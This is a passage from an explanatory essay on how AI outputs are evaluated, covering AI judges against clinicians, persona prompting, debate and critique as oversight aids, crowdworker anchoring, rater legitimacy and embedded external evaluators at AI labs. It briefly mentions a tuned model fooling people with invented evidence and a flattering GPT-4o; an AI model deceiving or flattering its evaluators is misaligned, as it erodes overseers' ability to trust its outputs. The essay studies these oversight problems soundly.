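| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 | 2.65 |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 one match, but its results give two.)

Among the AI judges, Gemini gave the largest scoring advantage to answers from its own model family, but clinicians gave an even larger one to answers written by other clinicians. These higher scores don't prove favouritism, because the answers may have been better. A Rwandan clinician, for example, could have good reasons to prefer a colleague's answer that suits the local clinic. Developers should still avoid having a model judge answers from its own family where they can, because Gemini's scores alone can't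 show whether favouritism or better answers explain the advantage.

The AI judges were consistent, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 between repeated runs of the same judge. Agreement averaged 0.53 between different AI judges, 0.32 between clinicians, and 0.22 between an AI judge and a clinician. The AI judges were also cheap. Claude, the most expensive, cost about $0.12 per answer, while the clinicians earned $9.17 for each answer they scored.

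On demographic bias, however, the AI judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score, and the clinicians disagreed. Because the judges were consistent, running one again or adding another would have produced the same mistake. The researchers also tried combining judges into juries. A jury that gave all five judges equal weight matched the clinicians on only one criterion. The best jury matched them on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new scores.

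Most judges' judgments also differed more from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, although GPT-OSS's differed less. The researchers used different questions for the two languages, which could explain some of the change.

Other medical studies report much better results. Williams and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's HealthBench, GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed 93.1% of the time (0.85 after correcting for chance). *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that agreed strongly with physicians and scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

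The results probably differ because experts had specified more in advance for HealthBench, which checks whether an answer contains specific information that physicians chose for that case. In the Rwandan study, the AI judges had to rate how well an answer showed understanding of the local context or avoided bias, so they had to supply the knowledge themselves. But the studies also used different models and answers, and the Rwandan judges' prompts didn't include local clinical guidelines, which might have helped. The clinicians' agreed scores could also be wrong, so an AI judge may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with them.

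### Asking a model to judge as someone else

A developer might try to fix a judge's blind spots by telling it to answer as a member of a particular group, which would be far cheaper than recruiting people from that group. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this idea with 23 open models. The models rated tweets for intimacy, online comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, all on five-point scales. The researchers compared the probability each model assigned to each rating with the ratings that members of each group had given the same text.

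Without instructions about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile, such as "Black" or "woman", helped ten of eleven pretrained models. For models also trained to follow instructions, the kind a developer would normally use as a judge, a profile made almost no difference on average. But it moved their ratings closer to those of White raters and men, and further from those of Black raters, Asian raters and women.

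The losses were largest for offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-trained model to judge as a Black person moved its ratings further from Black raters' ratings, by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the probability one step along the scale. The figure was 35% when the model was told to judge as a Black woman.

The models seem to have exaggerated or invented group differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored comments 0.052 more offensive than raters overall, but the Black profile raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores almost matched the overall average, but the female profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. Asian raters gave below-average politeness scores, but the Asian profile raised the models' scores.

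Each text had only about six ratings, so one or two people often represented a whole group. That makes individual comparisons noisy, but the researchers compared each model to the same people's ratings both before and after adding the profile, over thousands of texts. The results fit the earlier evidence that demographic labels provide little information about individual raters. A model given only the label has to fill in the rest, and apparently it often uses a stereotype.

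### Helping people to judge

Developers can also keep human evaluators and use AI to help them. For instance, a model can write a critique, such as "the summary leaves out the patient's allergy", which the person can check against the original text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques.

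A critique can be wrong or misleading. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and each tries to point out the other's mistakes, while a person or a weaker model decides who is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges picked it 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

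Those quotations matter because, in the study by Wen and colleagues, a single tuned model fooled people with invented evidence that an opponent could have challenged. Debate is less promising when the decisive point is too technical for the judge to follow or when no quotation can settle it. It also can't produce a correct answer to a question about values if none exists.

To test whether assistance works on problems that evaluators don't understand, researchers can choose a task that experts can check and have non-experts do it with help from a model. The non-experts can't consult the experts, who only mark the results at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version in which existing answer keys replaced the experts. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did better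 than the chatbot alone or people working alone. This design requires answers that someone can mark, so researchers have to assume that a method that passes will keep working on harder problems.

### When suggestions become the answer key

Assistance can go wrong if the model suggests the judgement itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community discussions. The main set came from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines. Workers chose from labels such as "vaccine hesitancy: mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each quotation. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

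| | Working alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People who saw suggestions were more confident and felt that they understood the task better, but they weren't faster. They spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful, which people working alone weren't asked. Both groups failed simple comprehension checks about equally often, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't noticeably change how helpful they found them.

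Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each group's majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same both times. A developer that used the assisted labels to test the model would have measured a large improvement when the model had not improved.

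The suggestions also changed what the discussions appeared to be about. People found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when working alone, and 19 with suggestions. This task has no certain answers, so GPT-4 may have helped people notice things they had missed. But agreement between the five people can't show whether it did, because they all saw the same suggestions. Developers can avoid this problem by having people record a judgement before they see the model's, or by keeping a separate set of unassisted labels for testing. The workers weren't specialists, and people who know a subject well may be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

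### Tuning without human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and removes evaluators' labels from the tuning stage. The idea is that a pretrained model already contains a lot of knowledge about, for example, which answers are true, so a developer can look for the set of labels that best fits together according to the model. The version designed for large datasets works as follows:

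1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. A program looks for contradictions, such as A being better than B and B being better than A. It keeps the consistent labels that the model considers most probable.
3. The developer divides the examples into several parts, trains a copy of the model on the labels for all but one part, and uses it to relabel the part left out. It does this for each part in turn.
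4. The program removes any new contradictions, the developer trains the model on the updated labels, and the process repeats.

This method tends to keep a label if the model can predict it from the other labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this method and debate as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent, meaning more probable as a whole according to the pretrained model. It reports that such methods have matched training on correct labels. It argues on theoretical grounds that a flexible model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, and that coherence helps select one likely to hold for new examples. The paper calls the whole process semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

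The method can't teach a preference that doesn't come naturally to the pretrained model. When tested on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. The same would apply to a company's house style or a new rule about which medical questions need a referral. The original version also struggles with long texts because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

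Coherent labels can also be wrong. If a model has learned a popular misconception, labels that consistently follow it may fit together as well as the correct ones. On a question that divides people, the method may favour whichever view dominates the training text. The pretraining biases that Christian and colleagues found would be harder to notice here, because no rater contradicts them. A developer would still need some trusted judgements to discover that the labels were wrong.

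### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics allows a stricter automatic check. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

If a result has a Lean proof, nobody has to trust the model or have an expert read the whole argument. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, since a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would also pass. A person who knows the field also has to judge whether the result is new or interesting.

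The remaining manuscripts need competent reviewers to check the argument as well. If 300 of them had no Lean proof and each took a specialist a week to check, one person would need about six years. An AI judge could help decide which to read first or point to suspicious steps, but its approval wouldn't amount to verification.

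## Who has a rightful claim to judge?

Nobody needs special standing to check a proof. But when people disagree about how a chatbot should behave, they can object to who made the decision as well as to the decision itself. Suppose somebody who has waited two months to see a psychiatrist asks a chatbot how to come off an antidepressant without one. Reply A gives a general schedule for reducing the dose and lists symptoms that need urgent care. Reply B explains why stopping suddenly is risky, refuses to give a schedule and suggests asking a pharmacist. A pharmacist could say whether A's schedule is sound, but that wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should give it to a stranger.

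### Three roles for raters

Coyne argues that raters can play three roles in decisions like this, and that developers rarely say which one they intend. Raters can *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide *evidence* about facts or public opinion. Or they can hold *authority*, in which case their decision counts because they represent the public, even if the designers think it is wrong. The table applies these roles to the antidepressant question.

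| Role | Who should judge | What to ask them | When the company may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who usually agree with the designers | Which reply best fits company policy on medical advice? | Whenever it thinks they are wrong |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the drug, such as pharmacists | Given what you know, is this schedule safe for the people likely to ask? | When it has better evidence |
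| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who are good at predicting what others think | Would most people find it acceptable for a chatbot to give this schedule? | It needs better evidence to dispute the finding, but can accept it and still keep its policy |
| Authority | A random or representative group | Should the chatbot be able to give this schedule? | Not just because it disagrees |

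Suppose company policy forbids schedules, but 70% of the raters choose A. If their job was to extend the company's judgement, they have misapplied the policy, and the company can correct their labels or replace them. If they are pharmacists who consider the schedule safe, the company has reason to think its policy is too cautious. If they are a sample of the public, the useful finding is the 70/30 split, which a majority rule would throw away. The company has to allow A only if the raters hold authority.

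Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has any such authority. A group can acquire it if its members are randomly chosen or representative and the developer agrees to follow their decisions, much as a government can set up an independent agency and then not interfere. The group's discretion still has limits, and it couldn't declare that "harmful" means "dull". But the comparison with government overstates how firmly a company is bound, because a company can usually just stop following the group, while a government that overrides an independent agency may have to change a law or defend itself in court.

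### Roles that conflict

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its own researchers. That makes sense when raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but it would bias a panel meant to represent the public. Suppose 60% of the public prefers policy A and the rest prefer policy B, as the company does. If screening removes half of the people who prefer A and nobody who prefers B, only 43% of the remaining panel prefers A. The company could then truthfully report that most of a panel recruited from the public agreed with its policy.

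Coyne calls this danger "responsibility laundering". If a company claims to have deferred to experts or the public but keeps control of the result, it appears to share the blame for harm that is still its own responsibility. Coyne presents this as a risk and does not accuse any particular company of it.

Asking raters to follow the company and also give independent evidence usually fails too, because they can't aim at both the truth and the company's opinion where the two differ. The exception is a company that only wants to get the facts right, since its raters serve it best by ignoring its opinions. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as they are in a trial jury. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries are often right and partly because the jurors come from the public.

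Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A conscientious rater could have judged "harmless" by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree, but doesn't test the idea.

### Different judges for different parts of an answer

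Coyne proposes a different process for each kind of judgment. The developer would leave tone mainly to its own designers, have people with the relevant knowledge evaluate medication doses, survey the community about what is offensive, and give a representative group authority over political controversies. For the antidepressant question, pharmacists could check the schedule, the company could choose the tone, and a representative group could decide whether chatbots should give schedules at all. Outsiders can then see who decided what, which is a clear advantage over one overall rating.

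The developer still has to combine the results into one training signal. Suppose reply A scores 0.9 for medical quality and 0.4 for public acceptability, while reply B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A wins if medical quality gets more than about 57% of the weight, and B wins if it gets less. So whoever sets the weight chooses the reply, even if the pharmacists and the public do their jobs perfectly. Coyne acknowledges the problem and reasonably responds that any single reward already contains hidden weights. But Coyne suggests using the same three roles to decide who sets the weights, and somebody has to make that decision too.

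People can also disagree about which role a question calls for. Coyne gives a representative group authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A critic could reply that users' access to a true answer shouldn't depend on a vote. The company also controls what the public can vote on if it decides which questions count as political.

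### The developer, its experts and its users

The best argument for leaving these decisions to the developer is that somebody has to answer for them. If A's schedule injures a patient, the company can't reasonably blame a thousand anonymous voters. Coyne adds that developers have a reputation to protect and some right to decide how their products talk to people. The strongest objection is that a few employees, whom the public can't remove, set the behaviour of a system that hundreds of millions of people use. Their employer also makes money when people keep using it, and people can like a model that serves them badly, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

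Domain experts have the best claim to judge factual questions, but not to judge how much risk a patient should be free to take. They may also have a stake in the answer. Psychiatrists and pharmacists, for example, could sincerely believe that patients should always consult a professional, a view that favors their own professions.

Users know what they meant to ask, and they bear many of the consequences of a bad answer, but other people can bear some too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most users say yes, but nobody has asked the copyright holders, who the paper suggests might reasonably have a veto.

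### Giving more seats to the people affected

People who suffer from a model's outputs have an obvious complaint if nobody consults them, and they often know more about the harm than other people do. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) describe a system that lets a developer give such people more influence:

1. The developer starts with a dataset of judgements by raters from different groups.
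2. It sets up a jury by assigning seats to raters with particular characteristics.
3. The system repeatedly draws raters to fill those seats and predicts how each would judge a new item, using a model of that individual's past judgements.
4. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

Suppose a group that is frequently targeted for abuse makes up 10% of the raters. If 80% of its members and 30% of the other raters would call a certain comment toxic, then 35% of all raters would call it toxic. If the targeted group made up half of the raters instead, the figure would rise to 55%, which could change the decision.

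Coyne classes jury learning under authority because it concerns who should decide. Gordon and colleagues argue, in a passage Coyne quotes, that no classifier can satisfy every user, so somebody has to choose. Their system makes that choice visible, but the developer still makes it. The jurors never see the new comment, because the system only predicts what they would say, so they can't change their minds after hearing from each other.

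It can also be hard to say who is affected. One patient might come to harm by following the antidepressant schedule without supervision, while another might stop taking the drug overnight because the chatbot refused to provide a schedule. A veto for people harmed by the schedule would not help people harmed by the refusal, and a veto for both groups would rule out both replies.

### Asking the public

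On questions where reasonable people keep disagreeing, nobody has an obviously better claim to judge than anyone else, which is the best argument for a representative or randomly chosen public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used public input to write the principles for training a model. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model. The model did at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

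The participants supplied and ranked the statements, but they didn't control how the statements were used. The project's four leaders turned them into principles, and another member of the team trained the models and ran most of the tests. *C3AI* points out that previous work had not investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. People whose rule was included therefore couldn't be sure that it had any effect.

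*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the more basic objection that the process amounts to majority rule. If 55% of participants want a chatbot to avoid religious subjects, the other 45% have to use a chatbot that avoids those subjects. That may be acceptable when people win some votes and lose others, but it is harder to defend when the same minority loses every time.

OpenAI ran a more international exercise in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored some criteria for a good reply and wrote criteria of their own. About a third lived in the US, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and all had to be able to read English.

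An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. This doesn't mean that they agreed with 80% of the document, which they didn't comment on directly. The AI model had to interpret vague rules, and OpenAI says that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it did so. The biggest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

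OpenAI looked for possible changes in two ways. In one, an AI model proposed edits and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and an AI model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed, but the automated method missed, that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent.

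The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, gives three outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
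| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needed more research and safeguards, although OpenAI already supported the idea |

OpenAI had a reasonable case for turning down tailored political content. Participants saw one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a million personalised messages. But in turning it down, OpenAI treated their answers as evidence of public opinion to weigh against other things. OpenAI also chose the prompts and replies, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

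OpenAI disclosed all of this, so it would be unfair to accuse the announcement of responsibility laundering. The accusation is stronger against OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. People have some influence, but not control, when they can only make proposals for a company to accept or reject.

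A later release shows how disagreement can also disappear when researchers summarise what people said. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of the criteria from the same study, covering 986 prompts, along with a shorter version that has at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the reply to explain the relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither request, so a developer that trained on it alone would not see that people had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the participants' dominant views.

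### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people's preferences are the wrong target, no matter whose they are. Preferences change over time, sometimes because of an addictive or oppressive environment, and a system that satisfies them can reinforce the damage. Some choices are so hard that people have no settled ranking of the options. What people would enjoy can also differ from what they think is right, as in the copyright example.

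The researchers propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. A good general assistant, in their sketch, doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. It helps people make hard choices without choosing for them, puts their deeper values ahead of a momentary request, and refuses to harm others. A self-driving car would have different norms, starting with the rules of the road.

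Raters would still have work to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters in existing projects mostly judge whether a reply meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than saying what they themselves would want as users. Their choices help a model learn that standard. The proposal therefore mainly changes who sets the standard and how. A practical advantage is that people can discuss a few principles much more easily than thousands of pairs of replies.

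People might not agree on the norms either. The researchers offer several answers. A developer could use norms that people would agree to under fair conditions. If a system has little effect on outsiders, each group could have its own norms. If it seriously affects others, the parties have a strong incentive to agree at least on minimum safety standards. Agreeing on norms should also be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

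The last answer is the most convincing. The first is the weakest, because somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to, and a developer that does this alone may conclude that they would have shared its own views. Norms also need interpreting. An assistant that respects a patient's autonomy and tries to prevent harm could give either reply to the antidepressant question, so even if everyone accepted the norm, a developer would still need someone to judge between A and B.

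### When developers choose their own evaluators

A developer that selects, pays and instructs its evaluators has a reason to prefer ones who won't embarrass it. Recent public argument about this has mostly concerned outside organisations that assess the risks of advanced models and their developers' safety practices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to independent external auditors or evaluators.

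Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't own shares in the company. A firm that owns no shares can still have a valuable business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

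On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

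| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Anthropic says that it can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing what they hide. These terms matter because evaluators like METR supply evidence but have no authority over the company, so a finding that the company can both ignore and keep secret may have no effect. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear has some basis,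 because details of how a company trained a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's risks.

Publication rights don't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still picks the evaluator. An organisation that wants to keep its access may soften a finding without being asked. Outside funding would help, and Anthropic has discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money. But enough outside funding is hard to find, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

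Employees also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, evaluators working inside the company won't learn much from employees who avoid them.

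OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

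## How can evaluators be selected and their judgements checked?

A developer that knows whose judgement should count still has to find those people, ask them something they all understand, and check the results. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because anyone relying on it could miss the deadline. The department that runs the chatbot can prevent much of this confusion before anyone starts rating.

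### Decide what to ask

The two reviewers answered different questions, and "Is this a good answer?" allows both. The department first has to say what the chatbot is for. If the aim is for eligible people to apply on time, it can replace the vague question with four specific ones:

1. Is every statement in the answer correct?
2. Does the answer include everything a person needs to apply on time?
3. Is the answer clear enough to follow?
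4. Should the chatbot encourage people to apply when they might not qualify?

It then has to work out which of these questions have a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts rating tasks into three types.

| Type of task | Chatbot example | What disagreement usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can observe the answer | Does the reply give the deadline? | Somebody made a mistake |
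| Guidelines can mostly define the answer | Is the reply clear enough to follow? | A mistake or a borderline case |
| The answer depends on the rater's experience and beliefs | Should the chatbot encourage doubtful applications? | People want different things |

Kraus and Kroll want researchers to remove unwanted variation ("noise") from every task, but to keep meaningful disagreement ("signal") where reasonable people differ. For questions that depend on beliefs, they warn against rules that try to settle every case. They describe researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

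Their own case study has a different problem. They had to choose between two classifiers, programs that stop controversial questions from reaching a company's chatbot. They took 50 questions that only the stricter classifier had flagged, and asked 80 people whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. People mostly leaned towards yes, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter classifier. But someone can think that a question about religion calls for a subjective response and still want the chatbot to answer it. To find out what users wanted, they should have asked people whether the chatbot should refuse to answer.

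### Find people for each question

Benefits officers are the obvious judges of whether an answer is correct and complete, because they know the current rules. Possible applicants are better judges of whether they could follow it. Language matters for both groups. The Hindustan Times article gives as examples a reply in Telugu full of official jargon that no farmer would understand, and a reply in perfect Hindi that describes a procedure replaced three months earlier.

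The fourth question is about values, so the department needs to hear from people on both sides of the decision, such as applicants who could lose a day on a hopeless claim and others who could miss money they are owed. It should also tell them whether they are advising or deciding.

Kraus and Kroll recommend listing the characteristics likely to affect people's answers, then recruiting a sample that varies in those ways. For this chatbot, these might include language, disability and experience with official forms. The right sample depends on the users. In their case study, they accepted only fluent English speakers with a degree because they were trying to match the users of a business product. The same filter would exclude many of the people who most need help with a benefits application.

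The department should test whether officers know the rules, rather than infer this from how often they agree with each other. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), biomedical experts checking medical claims agreed with each other slightly less than lay people did, so a department that hired on agreement alone would have chosen the lay people.

### Train them and try out the questions

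*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how five researchers trained for three weeks before extracting the same kinds of information from 284 papers. Each researcher first coded ten papers alone. The three less senior members then compared their results with the leaders' in individual meetings, and the team clarified ambiguous definitions before trying five more papers. One leader later rechecked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

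The department could do the same with about thirty chatbot answers, including a few without deadlines. Kraus and Kroll suggest practice rounds and short sessions, since tired raters make more mistakes. If the raters disagree about an answer, the department should find out why before changing anything. The Hindustan Times article recommends a different response to each cause:

- If a rater overlooked the missing date, correct the rating.
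- If the instructions never mentioned deadlines, add them and recheck earlier answers.
- If the user's question lacked essential information, the chatbot should have asked for it instead of guessing.
- If raters have different priorities, the department should decide between them and not leave it to a majority of contractors.

Training works best for the first two questions. On the fourth, an instructor who keeps explaining the "right" answer will get people to agree by teaching them the department's opinion.

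### Decide how many people judge each answer

If the department can afford 1,000 ratings, it could have one person judge each of 1,000 answers, or ten people judge each of 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to investigate this choice.

Researchers started with real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive text and tweets about jobs. They then simulated a pool of human raters and two AI models that labelled the same items. One model's labels followed the same distribution as people's, while they added errors to the other's. They looked for the smallest budget that could show a statistically significant difference between the models, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget.

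They compared the models' labels with people's in several ways. One was whether the most common label matched. Another was how closely the whole spread of labels matched, so that a 60/40 split counted differently from a 90/10 split.

| Ratings of | Most common label: total ratings, raters per item | Whole spread: total ratings, raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
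| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Job tweets, changes of job | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

More raters make it easier to measure how much opinions vary. Three raters can only produce approval shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 60% of applicants can follow an answer, three randomly chosen applicants will all approve it 22% of the time, but ten will all approve it less than 1% of the time. When only the most common label matters, researchers usually learn more from labels on new items than from extra opinions about old ones.

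The usual three to five raters per item can be a poor compromise. Results for the spread of ratings generally became more reliable as the number of raters per item rose. But when the researchers added the fewest errors to the second model, reliability fell until there were about ten raters per item, then rose. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), two of the researchers therefore say that evaluations often need more than ten raters per item to reflect the range of opinion, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are allocated well.

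But using more than ten raters per item isn't a general rule. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per comment, the test covers about eight comments, and with 250 ratings and 240 raters per tweet, it covers one tweet. So few items can be enough to separate two simulated models, but a department can't check eligibility, deadlines, payments and appeals with eight answers. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest margin of error instead of the clearest statistical difference, ten or fewer raters worked best for the spread on all five sets of ratings. They also haven't tested their advice by collecting new ratings.

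The simulations treated each rating as independent, but a strict person tends to be strict about everything. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked individual raters across items. On one measure of the spread, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100, the most they tested, for DICES and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. For the most common label, the best number stayed at one for toxic comments but rose from one to 40 for DICES. So even the advice to use few raters for majority verdicts depends on the data and the method.

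*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) ranked systems by the quality of their output and found that fewer raters were enough. Rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

The department could reasonably split its budget between officers and applicants. One officer could check 400 answers for accuracy and completeness, and a second could check 100 of the same answers. The other 500 ratings could come from 25 applicants, each judging whether they could follow the same 20 answers. The 400 answers checked by officers would cover a wide range of topics, and having many applicants rate the same answers would show how much their opinions vary.

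### Measure agreement

Suppose the two officers judge their 100 shared answers without seeing each other's ratings.

| | Second officer accepts | Second officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First officer accepts** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **First officer rejects** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, which sounds good. But both accept most answers, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to the content. If each accepted answers at random at their usual rate, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. Expected agreement by chance is therefore 78.1%, after rounding. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the officers got from chance to perfect agreement:

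kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Of the 20 answers that at least one officer rejected, both rejected only five. If most of the 15 disputed answers lack a deadline, the instructions probably need revising.

Kappa can also make competent raters look unreliable. If the same officers had agreed on 85 of the 100 answers but each had accepted about half of the 100, kappa would be about 0.70. Kappa drops when one verdict is much more common than the other, a problem that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls a paradox. If both officers accept 95 answers and disagree on the other five, they agree 95% of the time, but kappa is just below zero. Two experts may accept nearly every answer because nearly all of them are right, and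 *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* repeats the criticism that kappa gives no credit for agreement due to expertise.

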